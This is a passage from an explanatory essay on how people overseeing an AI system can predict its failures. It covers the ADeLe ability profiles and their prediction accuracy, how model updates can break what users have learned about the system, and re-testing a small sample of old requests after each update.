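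The profiles also help explain results that seem contradictory. One small DeepSeek model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It scored 90.5% on a mathematics benchmark that typically demanded levels of 2, 1 and 0, but 13.3% on one that demanded levels of 4 or 5. Someone who knew only that both benchmarks tested "mathematical reasoning" would have expected similar scores.

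Zhou and colleagues predict success on a new question with a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, rather than with the profile itself. They train a separate forest for each model on the questions that model has already answered. Its inputs are the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

The table shows the average accuracy of these programs. The AUC here measures how well they rank questions the model gets right above those it gets wrong. The last column is a calculation of what this could mean for an overseer who checks the 200 requests, out of 1,000, that are predicted most likely to fail. It assumes that the system fails 100 of the 1,000 and that the predictions for successes and failures form two bell curves of equal width.

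| Questions being predicted | AUC | Calibration error | Failures found in 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 1 point | about 64 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points | about 59 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points | about 50 |
| No ability to predict | 0.50 | – | 20 |

Even on unfamiliar benchmarks, predictions of this quality would let her find more than twice as many failures as checking at random, though she would still miss half of them. An office's own requests are probably most like the third row, since they may differ from anything in the benchmarks.

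Microsoft's *ADeLe* page reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. This appears to be the AUC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right. The preprint reports an AUC of 0.85 for GPT-4o on new tasks.

Zhou and colleagues compared the programs with other automatic predictors. One of these, a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions, did as well as the programs on familiar tasks (0.84) and slightly worse on new ones (0.79). Zhou and colleagues don't report how well people would have predicted the same answers, so any advantage over an overseer's own judgement is unknown.

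ADeLe avoids the main weakness of the ability model, because a system can be strong on one scale and weak on another. But its scales still describe demands in terms that make sense to people. Two questions that differ by one word, like those about moving a couch and a lamp, would probably get nearly the same ratings, so the program would predict nearly the same result for both. An overseer can use it to identify risky kinds of tasks, but it may miss a failure on a question very similar to one the system answers correctly.

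The present version also covers only text, so it can't help with photographs. It has few questions hard enough to test the strongest models. The AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 between new tasks and new benchmarks for the reasoning models in the study, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. All 15 models are now old, and stronger ones will need harder questions.

### When an update breaks what people have learned

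What an overseer has learned about a system may stop being true when its developer changes it, even if the change improves it. Suppose the old system gets 80 of the manager's 100 monthly deposits right. She has learned which 20 it gets wrong and does those herself without error. The new system gets 85 right.

If it gets the original 80 right and five more, her habits still work, and she can gradually hand over the extra five. But if it gets 70 of the original 80 right, along with 15 of the other 20, and she carries on as before, ten tenants will receive the wrong deposit, when previously none did.

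Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested such updates in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). People labelled objects over 150 rounds, and could either accept an AI's recommendation or pay to get the right answer. Halfway through, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams did better after the update if the AI made no new kinds of error, but worse if it did, even though the AI was more accurate.

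A developer can reduce this problem by training the new system with an extra penalty for mistakes that the old one didn't make. The penalty usually lowers accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes adapting the update to each user to reduce this loss. In one test, the average results for different versions of the method ranged from a 10% improvement in the trade-off between accuracy and new mistakes to a 6% deterioration.

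This approach changes the system to suit the way overseers already infer its competence. In principle, developers could also penalise errors on tasks that people find easy, so that new users' expectations would be more accurate from the start. This might reduce accuracy on harder tasks, and it would help only if people then became less likely to miss the remaining errors.

Overseers have to redo most of the other methods after a major update. Teaching requires tasks with known answers, fresh results from the new system and time for people to unlearn the old lessons. ADeLe takes less work to repeat because the ratings of its questions don't change. Someone must still run the new model on the questions and score its answers, but training the prediction program took about four seconds per model in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Zhou and colleagues also found that a smaller set of questions produced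 nearly the same ability profiles.

More simply, the lettings manager could keep a random sample of 30 old requests that the system got right and run them again after each update. If the new version fails one in eight of the requests the old one handled, as in the deposit example, she has a 98% chance of seeing at least one new error. If it fails only one in 80, her chance is about 31%, so finding no errors would rule out a serious loss but not a small one.
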